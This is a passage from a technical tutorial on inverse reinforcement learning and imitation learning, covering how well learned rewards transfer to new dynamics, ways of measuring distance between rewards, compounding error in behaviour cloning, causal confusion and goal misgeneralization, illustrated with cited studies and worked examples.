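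Part of this check can be done before recording any demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a noisily optimal expert, the directions that demonstrations can reveal depend on the dynamics and the features but not on the expert's reward. A policy that acts at random is enough to compute them.

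To find the undecided directions that matter, the engineer can raise and lower the weights along each one, retrain the policy for the new environment, and see whether it behaves differently. The robot goes through the puddle when the puddle weight is 0 and over the grass when it is −0.9, so someone has to demonstrate or state how strongly it should avoid puddles.

### What a second environment adds

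One demonstration on a map with a puddle shows only that the expert prefers grass. To learn by how much, the algorithm needs maps with different trade-offs. If the expert crosses 17 cells of grass to avoid one cell of puddle, but drives through the puddle when the way round is 19 cells, then a puddle is between 17 and 19 times as bad as grass. Each well-chosen map can halve the remaining range, so a few are enough to estimate the ratio closely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that a learner that can choose any environment can identify a reward on d states to within ε after observing behaviour in O(log(d/ε)) environments.

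Changing the dynamics also helps with shaping. The shaping term in the formula of Cao and colleagues contains P, so a function v that has no effect on behaviour under one set of dynamics will usually have an effect under another. Suppose experts with the same reward act in two environments, with dynamics P and P̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃. The environments are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

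w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

holds for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. In that case, Cao and colleagues prove, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant is harmless as long as the policy can't end the task early.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition more intuitively, saying that the reward stays ambiguous if some shaping in one environment is identical to some shaping in the other. For the maze with 49 cells, a match must satisfy 245 equations with 98 unknowns, which is unlikely if the actions have clearly different effects in the two environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of experts,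 but shows that identification can fail when the state includes variables outside the agent's control, such as the weather. For example, a driver's choice of route wouldn't reveal a love of sunshine, because it has no effect on the weather.

These theorems assume that the algorithm knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the conclusion can fail with a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, and the expert wants to be in one of them. In one environment, the actions have no effect. In the other, a single action in a single state changes the transition probabilities by β. The condition for identifying the reward holds for any β above zero, but if β is small, the exact reverse of the expert's reward fits both environments almost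 perfectly, and a policy trained on it does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets of rewards that remain possible after demonstrations in each one. A slightly damp road is too similar to a dry one for an engineer to learn much more about the reward by adding it as a second environment.

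Villin and colleagues tested how much the choice of environments matters. They generated small random decision problems with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories, and measured its worst loss in value over 1,000 unseen dynamics. Some methods learned from a single set of dynamics and others from ten sets. The results cover two cases, one where the ten sets differed from one another about equally and one where they differed unevenly.

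| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly different | Worst loss × 100, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses among ten dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, cycling through ten dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one set of dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With a single set of dynamics, IRL transferred worse than behaviour cloning, even though transfer is its main claimed advantage. The problems had no meaningful features, such as road type, that might have helped the reward generalise. Still, an engineer with demonstrations from one environment should not assume that a learned reward will transfer better than a copied policy. GAIL's result is unsurprising because the method leaves no reward to reuse.

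The learner in the top row requests its next demonstration under the dynamics that would add most to what it already has. In a test with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, a noisily optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than the others.

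Villin and colleagues also prove a two-term bound on the loss in a new environment. The first term shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward, such as the puddle weight, that none of the training environments reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

### How new dynamics can reverse a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the danger of changed dynamics with a slippery grid. An agent that moves right lands in the cell to the right, the one above it or the one below it, with equal probability. The other moves slip in the same way. Now compare two rewards, with numbers chosen to fit their example:

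- The plain reward gives 1 for any landing to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any landing to the left.
- The diagonal reward gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left.

On the slippery grid, moving right earns 1 on average under the plain reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, which is also 1, under the diagonal reward. Moving left earns −1 under both, and moving up or down earns 0, so we can't tell the two rewards apart from any behaviour on this grid. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, the agent moves right under the plain reward and left under the diagonal reward.

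A reward that ignores where the agent lands avoids this trap, but shaping can still change which policy is best, even if only the discount factor changes. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a shop first. Shaping adds 99 points for driving to the shop and subtracts 100 for driving on from there. With γ = 0.99, the later loss counts for 99 when the driver chooses, so the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.95, it counts for only 95, so stopping gains 4 points. If stopping was otherwise 3 points worse than going home, the new policy stops every time.

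Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different sets of dynamics, however similar, two rewards can fit the same behaviour under one and be as far apart as possible under the other. This also holds for any two different discount factors, if actions have some effect. Similarity between the two settings doesn't help because nothing limits the size of the undecided part. In the shop example, replacing 99 and 100 with 9,900 and 10,000 would give the shop 400 extra points.

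This is a worst case that allows rewards of any shape and size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when rewards come from a bounded set, a reward learned from one expert can transfer when the dynamics change slightly. This gives engineers good reason to penalise large weights during fitting, since very large rewards that cancel out in the training environment are the most likely to cause problems in other environments.

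The rule for choosing one reward from those that fit the demonstrations also affects how the policy behaves in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe picking any reward that fits as a "best-case" method, because it works if the pick is right. Other methods plan for the worst reward in the set, or for an average. Averaging requires an assumption about which rewards are likely, and even the obvious one, that every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal.

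### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing the weights of two rewards directly can be misleading. On the map without puddles, the weights (0.5, −0.5) and (0.05, −0.05) look different but train the same policy. A good measure of the distance between rewards therefore ignores differences that cannot affect behaviour.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between rewards called EPIC. It removes the effect of shaping from both rewards and computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC is easy to use because it needs no model of the dynamics, but the distance it gives between the plain and diagonal rewards is the same on a slippery grid as on a dry one.

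STARC, a family of measures that Skalse and Abate use, takes the dynamics into account. One way to compute it starts by choosing any policy π and replacing the reward for each state and action with

E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s) ]

where S′ is the random next state. This is how much better action a is than following π, and neither shaping nor the diagonal trick changes it. The next step divides the result by its length, so that doubling a reward makes no difference. In the version Skalse and Abate use as standard, which removes shaping in a slightly different way, the distance is then half the ordinary distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss when an algorithm trains on one reward and the other is true.

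Suppose the delivery robot's only task is to choose a surface, over and over. Removing shaping then amounts to subtracting the average. With only road and grass available, the learned and true rewards both become (0.71, −0.71), so the distance between them is 0. Adding puddles changes the learned reward to (0.71, −0.71, 0) and the true reward to (0.47, 0.34, −0.81). The distance is now 0.67, and Skalse and Abate consider anything above 0.5 very large.

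In practice the true reward is unknown, so the engineer has to compare candidates with one another. The engineer can reasonably fit several rewards and compute the distances between them twice, once with the training dynamics and once with those of the new environment. If the candidates are close together in training and far apart in the new environment, the demonstrations don't determine what to do there. The engineer must deliberately vary the candidates in the undecided directions, because ten runs that all start the puddle weight at zero will agree perfectly even though they all send the robot into the puddle.

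### Adversarial IRL and rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues designed to produce reusable rewards, deals with shaping by giving it a separate place in the model. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert from the learner. The discriminator uses a score with two parts,

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

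and estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)). Here g is the reward, and h absorbs any shaping. After training, the engineer throws h away and trains a new policy on g.

The function g must depend only on the state. Shaping involves the next state, which depends on the action, so a function of the current state normally can't reproduce it. Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are suitably connected.

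The researchers ran two transfer tests. In one, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze, and then they moved the walls. In the other, a four-legged robot called Ant learned to run, and then they shrank and disabled two of its legs so that it needed a new gait. The table shows average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| What the new environment received | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
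|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward that depends on the state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward did nearly as well as the true reward in the maze and reached about 41 per cent of the true reward's score on the ant. The fairest comparison is with the other AIRL reward, which was also used to train a new policy and failed in both tests. The state-only results are impressive, but they come from only two tasks.

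Cao and colleagues later pointed out that Fu and colleagues didn't specify precisely what role actions play in their condition, and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. For example, the behaviour of an agent with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward, however well the states connect. For deterministic dynamics, the corrected condition links two states if different actions can lead to them from the same state, and requires a chain of links between every pair of states.

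A chessboard on which the agent must move one square up, down or sideways every turn fails this condition. The agent alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one changes no decision. Letting the agent wait on a square makes the condition hold, because the agent can then choose which colour to be on.

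Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is also restrictive, because a driver who dislikes hard braking, for example, cares about the action itself. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if a certain system of equations has a solution. The system has one equation for each combination of state and action but only one unknown for each state, so an arbitrary policy will generally fail this test. If the expert's policy fails by a wide margin, the engineer should let the reward depend on actions and collect demonstrations under several dynamics.

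AIRL would not have kept the delivery robot out of the puddle. The robot's true reward depends only on the state, and the moves can work the same way on both maps. The robot lacks any experience of puddles, and separating reward from shaping doesn't provide it.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

The results so far mostly assume the behavioural model is correct. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study what happens when it is wrong. One of their criteria is whether, given unlimited data, the learned reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one.

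By this criterion, the assumption that the expert is optimal tolerates no errors. If a driver drifts onto the verge by mistake, this assumption implies that the verge is exactly as good as the road. The Boltzmann model assumes that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the value of taking that action and continuing optimally. It tolerates any pattern of mistakes as long as the best action is still the most frequent one in every state. The model behind maximum entropy IRL falls between the two.

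None of the three works if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics. Suppose a driver prefers a reward of 5 now to a reward of 10 in twenty steps. This makes sense if the driver's discount factor is 0.95, because the later reward is then worth only 3.6 now. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 will infer that the later reward is at most 6.1, rather than 10. If the expert drove on a wet road and the algorithm assumes a dry one, it will mistake the longer braking distance for a preference for long gaps.

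Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a very small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the learned reward a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one, though in 2023 they had presumed that such an error would do little harm. This result is a serious concern when the demonstrators are human, because people's discounting doesn't follow the standard formula at all. Behavioural research suggests that it is closer to hyperbolic, with a steep drop at first and a slower one later.

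The proof covers the worst case among all possible rewards, and the worst case may be milder for a restricted set. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the reward, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors. An engineer can roughly gauge the danger by fitting the reward with several plausible discount factors and behavioural models, then comparing the resulting policies.

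Another option is to assume less about the expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. They keep every reward that is consistent with all the limits. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink this set if

ε < α / |Z|

where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the new one spends outside it. With 1,000 visited pairs and a fifth of the time spent on new ones, ε has to be below 0.0002. This is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs, so a typical reward is tiny. The condition favours a competent driver on unfamiliar roads over another excellent driver on the usual ones. A constant reward still passes every limit, so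 the method needs a further rule to exclude it.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both an expert's preferences and the expert's mistakes. They describe behaviour as the output of a planner, which is whatever turns a person's reward into actions, including mistaken ones. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.

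The "nasty" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator may want collisions and be good at causing them. Someone who hates collisions but always chooses the worst action for avoiding them would drive the same way, and so would someone who has no preferences and drives that way out of habit. Even a complete record of what the driver would do in every situation would fit all three explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually break such ties, doesn't help here. Reversing one sign in the planner and another in the reward turns a rational driver into a perversely irrational one, so the two descriptions are almost equally short. The habit explanation is also short, because it needs only the policy. A realistic account of a person's particular preferences and biases could well be longer than any of these. Some assumption about what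 counts as a mistake therefore has to come from outside the behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the algorithm has unlimited computing power and the person's full policy, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano argues that nobody knows how to solve even this version. An algorithm that assumes every action was intended can at best reproduce the person's performance, including the mistakes. To do better, it needs a model of those mistakes, which would be extremely complicated for human beings.

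A learner can match a good driver on the same roads without a theory of the driver's mistakes, but driving well on new roads depends on having the right reward.

Weak assumptions can also rule out the strangest explanations. The assumption that people choose good actions more often than bad ones excludes the perverse driver, and it is already part of the Boltzmann model. But this assumption does not rule out subtler errors. A driver who tailgates may enjoy it or may underestimate the risk, and in both cases the driver chooses what seems best to them.

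In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn the biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness. To break the tie that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, they either gave the algorithm some tasks whose rewards it already knew or started the network as a nearly optimal planner.

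Learning the planner could give a better reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss far outweighed the gain. For now, Shah and colleagues recommend combining what psychologists know about human biases with learning from data. For driving, an engineer might build in the fact that people react late and underestimate rare dangers, and use the recordings only to estimate by how much.

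## How to test the policy in states the expert never visited

A policy can fail in an unfamiliar state for several reasons, and the failures often look the same. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable or the movement late, and an observer can't tell which from the missed grasp alone. With apprenticeship learning, the learned reward may also be the cause.

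### Drift, a wrong reward or too little practice

Suppose a car trained on a careful driver's recordings leaves the road on an unfamiliar bend. It may have drifted, meaning that small steering errors took it off the expert's path and the policy could not recover. The learned reward may be wrong, for instance by scoring the verge as highly as the road. Or the reward may be right, but the policy practised only on gentle bends.

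To find out which, the engineer trains two new policies in the new environment, one on the learned reward and one on the true reward, using the same algorithm and the same amount of training for both. The engineer then scores the original policy and the two new ones on the true reward.

| Original policy | New policy, learned reward | New policy, true reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Drift or too little practice |
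| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Wrong reward |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Task impossible, or too hard for the training algorithm |

A learned reward can also be right but hard to train on, as Sapora and colleagues found in their maze tasks. To check, the engineer also scores both new policies on the learned reward. If the policy trained on the true reward earns more of the learned reward than the policy trained on it, the training algorithm missed a better policy and the learned reward may be right. If the policy trained on the learned reward earns more of it and still fails the task, the learned reward is wrong.

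A result can partly match more than one row, as with Fu and colleagues' disabled ant. GAIL's old policy was clearly unsuitable there, and the learned reward probably had faults too, since retraining on it produced much worse results than retraining on the true reward.

To tell drift from too little practice, the engineer runs the original policy again in the old environment, from the expert's starting points. If it fails there, particularly late in long runs, it is drifting. If it does well there and fails only on sharp bends, it probably lacks practice, and retraining on the same reward with more varied bends should fix it.

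Apprenticeship learning is normally used because the true reward is unknown, but an engineer can often write a reward for one test situation without being able to write one for the whole task. On a sharp bend, for example, staying on the road at a reasonable speed may be all that matters. If the engineer can't write such a reward, the expert can demonstrate what to do in the new situation, and people can judge how the learned policies compare.

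### Why small errors can ruin a long task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard analysis of drift. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the policy's total cost J then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + εT²

T is squared because a longer task gives more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the extra loss can be 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is total failure.

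A policy with an average error of 1 per cent over 100 steps could get the first step wrong on every run, though it would get the other 99 right if it were still on the expert's path. If the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, the policy loses all 100 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) confirms that the bound is tight, meaning that losses this large can occur.

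Errors spread evenly over the run do less damage. If the policy has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it loses about 37 steps out of 100 on average. Doubling the length of the task roughly triples the loss, to 114 steps out of 200.

Many mistakes are also recoverable. Ross and colleagues prove that if a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and the same error rate over the same 100 steps, the bound is 5 points rather than 100. However, ε now has to be the error rate in the states that the learner visits, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

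### What practice on a learned reward changes

A cloned policy learns only from the expert's recordings, so if it drifts towards the verge, it has no example of how to recover. In apprenticeship learning, the policy drives in the simulator during training, so it also learns from the results of its own errors. If the learned reward is low at the verge, reinforcement learning trains the policy to steer back, even though no recording shows how.

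Abbeel and Ng's method compares the expert's feature expectations with those from the learner's own complete trips, so any drift that affects the features shows up as a mismatch before training ends. Their guarantee therefore has no εT² term. Sun and van der Schaar point out that offline versions of IRL, which cannot interact with the environment, lose this advantage because they can't explore behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

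*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* quantifies how much knowing the dynamics helps. For a deterministic expert, N demonstrations, S states and H steps, the worst-case loss without that knowledge is of order SH²/N. An algorithm that knows the dynamics can reduce it to order SH^(3/2)/N. For a task of 100 steps, that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants. The analysis allows the policy to follow a different rule at every step, which makes it harder to learn than most practical policies.

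This method requires a lot of interaction with the environment. If one reinforcement learning run takes a million steps at ten steps a second, thirty passes through the loop amount to about 35 days of continuous driving, with many crashes along the way. This is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real road. Training in a simulator, however, protects only against the drift that the simulator reproduces. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the policy will learn to recover from skids in ways that don't work on a real road.

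### When behaviour cloning avoids the problem

Compounding error is now a weaker reason to prefer apprenticeship learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a clone trained with the log loss can learn a long task from no more demonstrations than a short one. The log loss, already the usual choice for language models, is the sum of −log π(a | s) over the expert's recorded actions.

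The log loss summed over a trajectory measures how unlikely the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy, so minimising it fits whole trajectories rather than isolated steps. Let p be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The value of p is the same whether the expert or the policy chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The policy's expected reward is then at most Rp below the expert's, where R is the largest possible total reward.

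This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, since p can be as large as εT and R as large as T. What is new is how much data it takes to make p small. For a deterministic expert, n demonstrations and a set of |Π| candidate policies, the loss is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the loss below 1 per cent of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

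The result has three main conditions. The candidates must include the expert's policy. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the task. R must not grow with length either. If a reward arrives at every step, R does grow, and the loss is proportional to H. Foster and colleagues also prove that no imitation algorithm can beat this rate in general, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert during training.

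Their experiments support the theory. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's loss, adjusted for the scale of the reward, did not grow with the length of the task. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

A human driver can see and hear things that a car's sensors miss, so the car may be unable to represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the clone's error, relative to that of the best available policy, then grows with the length of the task, H. A more robust version of cloning limits this growth to roughly a factor of H, and no method that trains by predicting the next step can do better.

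Experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator that takes a random action with probability η at each step, and a learner that has to do as well as the demonstrator would without those mistakes. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs then grows exponentially with the length of the run. With mistakes on 5 per cent of steps, about one in 169 runs of 100 steps has no mistakes, and about one in 28,500 runs of 200 steps. Asking the same unreliable expert what to do in the states the learner reaches avoids the exponential growth. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, this clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy and did about equally well when it was not.

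### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument also assumes that the learner chooses exactly the expert's action on most runs. This is possible with five discrete actions but not with a steering angle in driving, where a learner that comes within a hundredth of a degree still disagrees with the expert at every step.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous. This holds even if the system is stable, so that disturbances die away on their own, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. If an error grows by 10 per cent at each step, a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

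The problem arises because the learner doesn't know the dynamics. In the proof, two systems are consistent with the recordings, and each has its own expert. A learner that copies the expert closely has to commit to corrections that stabilise one system and destabilise the other. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

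This result covers any method that learns only from recordings, including IRL without further interaction, so fitting a reward offline and then training a policy on it offline gives no protection. But the result describes a worst case, and the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment also has continuous actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also find that cloning works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can help too, such as ones that predict a chunk of several actions and carry them all out before observing the system again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks stop errors from growing with the length of the task if the system is stable by itself. While a chunk runs, the policy can't react to its own errors, and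 the system has time to damp them. If the system is unstable, like a bicycle, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth.

Another common approach is to divide continuous actions into a limited number of bins, which makes exact agreement possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the performance lost to rounding grows only polynomially with episode length if the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth. More demonstrations do not remove the rounding error.

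All of these guarantees assume that the dynamics and starting states stay the same. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop* that even unlimited demonstrations guarantee nothing if the new environment leads to states that never occur in the old one. A policy can therefore be free of compounding error and still fail when the dynamics change, for example on ice.

### When more information makes imitation worse

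A policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake when it sees that the light is on. This fits the recordings well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

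Ordinary accuracy barely reflects the problem. Suppose the expert brakes once, for three seconds, in a 30-second recording with ten steps a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only 2 of the 300 steps, when braking starts and when it ends. It is therefore 99.3 per cent accurate, but it would never start braking if it were driving.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two sets of clones on the same demonstrations with the same kind of network, but only one set saw the previous action as part of the state. Both sets reached almost zero error on held-back recordings. The clones that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The clones that saw it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, they played worse despite having lower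 prediction error.

De Haan and colleagues cite similar evidence from earlier work by Wang and others in a realistic driving simulator. A clone that saw the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99). But when it drove, it had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the prediction errors and interventions.

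None of these experiments learned a reward. Apprenticeship learning should help, because a car that waits for its own brake light before braking will crash in the simulator and earn a low reward. But practice in the simulator doesn't fully protect against misleading inputs like the brake light. When *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) added such inputs to several control tasks, GAIL failed along with the methods that only copy, while a method that plans ahead at each decision was much more robust. The learned reward can also depend on the wrong cue, as it did when Tien and colleagues' robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth.

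Causal confusion is still a problem for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, including cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped and general-purpose robots that base their actions on the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Apart from the laborious remedy of asking the expert during training, each form has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another form. Some researchers attribute these failures to drift rather than causal confusion. For testing, the label matters less than the symptom, which *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes as low error on recordings but poor performance in use.

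An engineer can test whether the policy depends on a suspected cue by changing that cue and nothing else. If switching the dashboard light on makes the car brake on an empty road, the policy depends on the light. When the cue is hard to isolate, Pfrommer and colleagues suggest varying the starting state, which the engineer usually controls. Their method uses this variation to find inputs that don't influence the expert, without asking the expert anything.

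### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest examples of a correct reward producing a policy that fails in new states. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning on hand-written rewards, without demonstrations.

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. It had never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training.

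The agent fails because it was trained on too narrow a range of states, and retraining it on the same reward in the new levels would fix the behaviour. This is not reward hacking, because the agent scores poorly on the stated reward.

The proxy can also be a color or an object rather than a place. In one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests with keys and trained where there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

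A little variety in training can make a large difference. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze, however, an agent trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Engineers therefore can't rely on a standard amount of variety.

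Looking inside the agent can also mislead. The CoinRun agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. So the two parts had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

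Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell a misdirected policy from an incompetent one. They compare how probable the policy's path is for an agent pursuing some reward and for a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the target's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a 6.7 per cent probability. The method is essentially IRL applied to the learner's own behaviour. The calculation is intractable in large environments, but an engineer can still use the idea by fitting a reward function to the failed runs and checking what it rewards.

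When the reward is learned, either the reward or the policy can pick up the wrong goal. If every demonstration ends at a coin by the right-hand wall, the reward may favour the wall. Even if it favours the coin, the policy may learn to run right wherever the coin is. The engineer can tell these two failures apart by using the learned reward to score two states, one beside a coin in the middle of a level and one at the end with no coin. If the end scores higher, more training on that reward won't help.

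### Driving failures by difficulty

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured how driving policies fail as situations become less common. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model rated each segment's difficulty by predicting whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash in it. Difficulty is an indirect measure of rarity, but difficult segments are generally less frequent in the recordings.

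The study compares four methods. The clone was trained with log loss to choose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. MGAIL, a relative of GAIL, was trained in a simulator. SAC is ordinary reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward that penalises coming within about a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. BC-SAC combines that reward with cloning. The table shows the percentage of segments in which the car collided or left the road, after training on the full set of recordings.

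| Method | Reward | All segments | Hardest 50% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | None | 4.35 | 5.14 | 6.72 | 9.74 |
| MGAIL | Learned during training | 2.48 | 3.40 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| SAC | Hand-written | 6.66 | 4.12 | 4.64 | 5.29 |
| BC-SAC | Hand-written, plus cloning | 3.35 | 2.64 | 2.88 | 3.72 |

MGAIL failed less often than the clone at every level of difficulty, so practice in the simulator helped. MGAIL was also the best method on ordinary driving, but its failure rate almost tripled on the hardest segments, while BC-SAC's hardly rose. The harder sets come from a different period than the full set, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

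Some of MGAIL's failures seem to come from training on too few hard examples. Training it only on the hardest tenth of segments cut its failure rate on the hardest 1 per cent from 7.28 to 4.21. The same change cut BC-SAC's rate to 2.59, 38 per cent below MGAIL's. Lu and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap reflects MGAIL's lack of an explicit penalty for collisions. A discriminator can't easily distinguish a slight scrape from normal driving, and in a sample of 80 hard segments, MGAIL clipped other objects 16 times and BC-SAC 8 times.

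The safer policies also drove shorter distances. SAC covered only 78 per cent of the expert's distance, while MGAIL covered more than 99 per cent. The other road users replayed their recorded movements without reacting, which accounts for some collisions. The study doesn't include the kind of reusable reward IRL is meant to learn, so it shows the value of practice and of an explicit penalty, but not how well a learned penalty would work.

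### Robots in new positions and scenes

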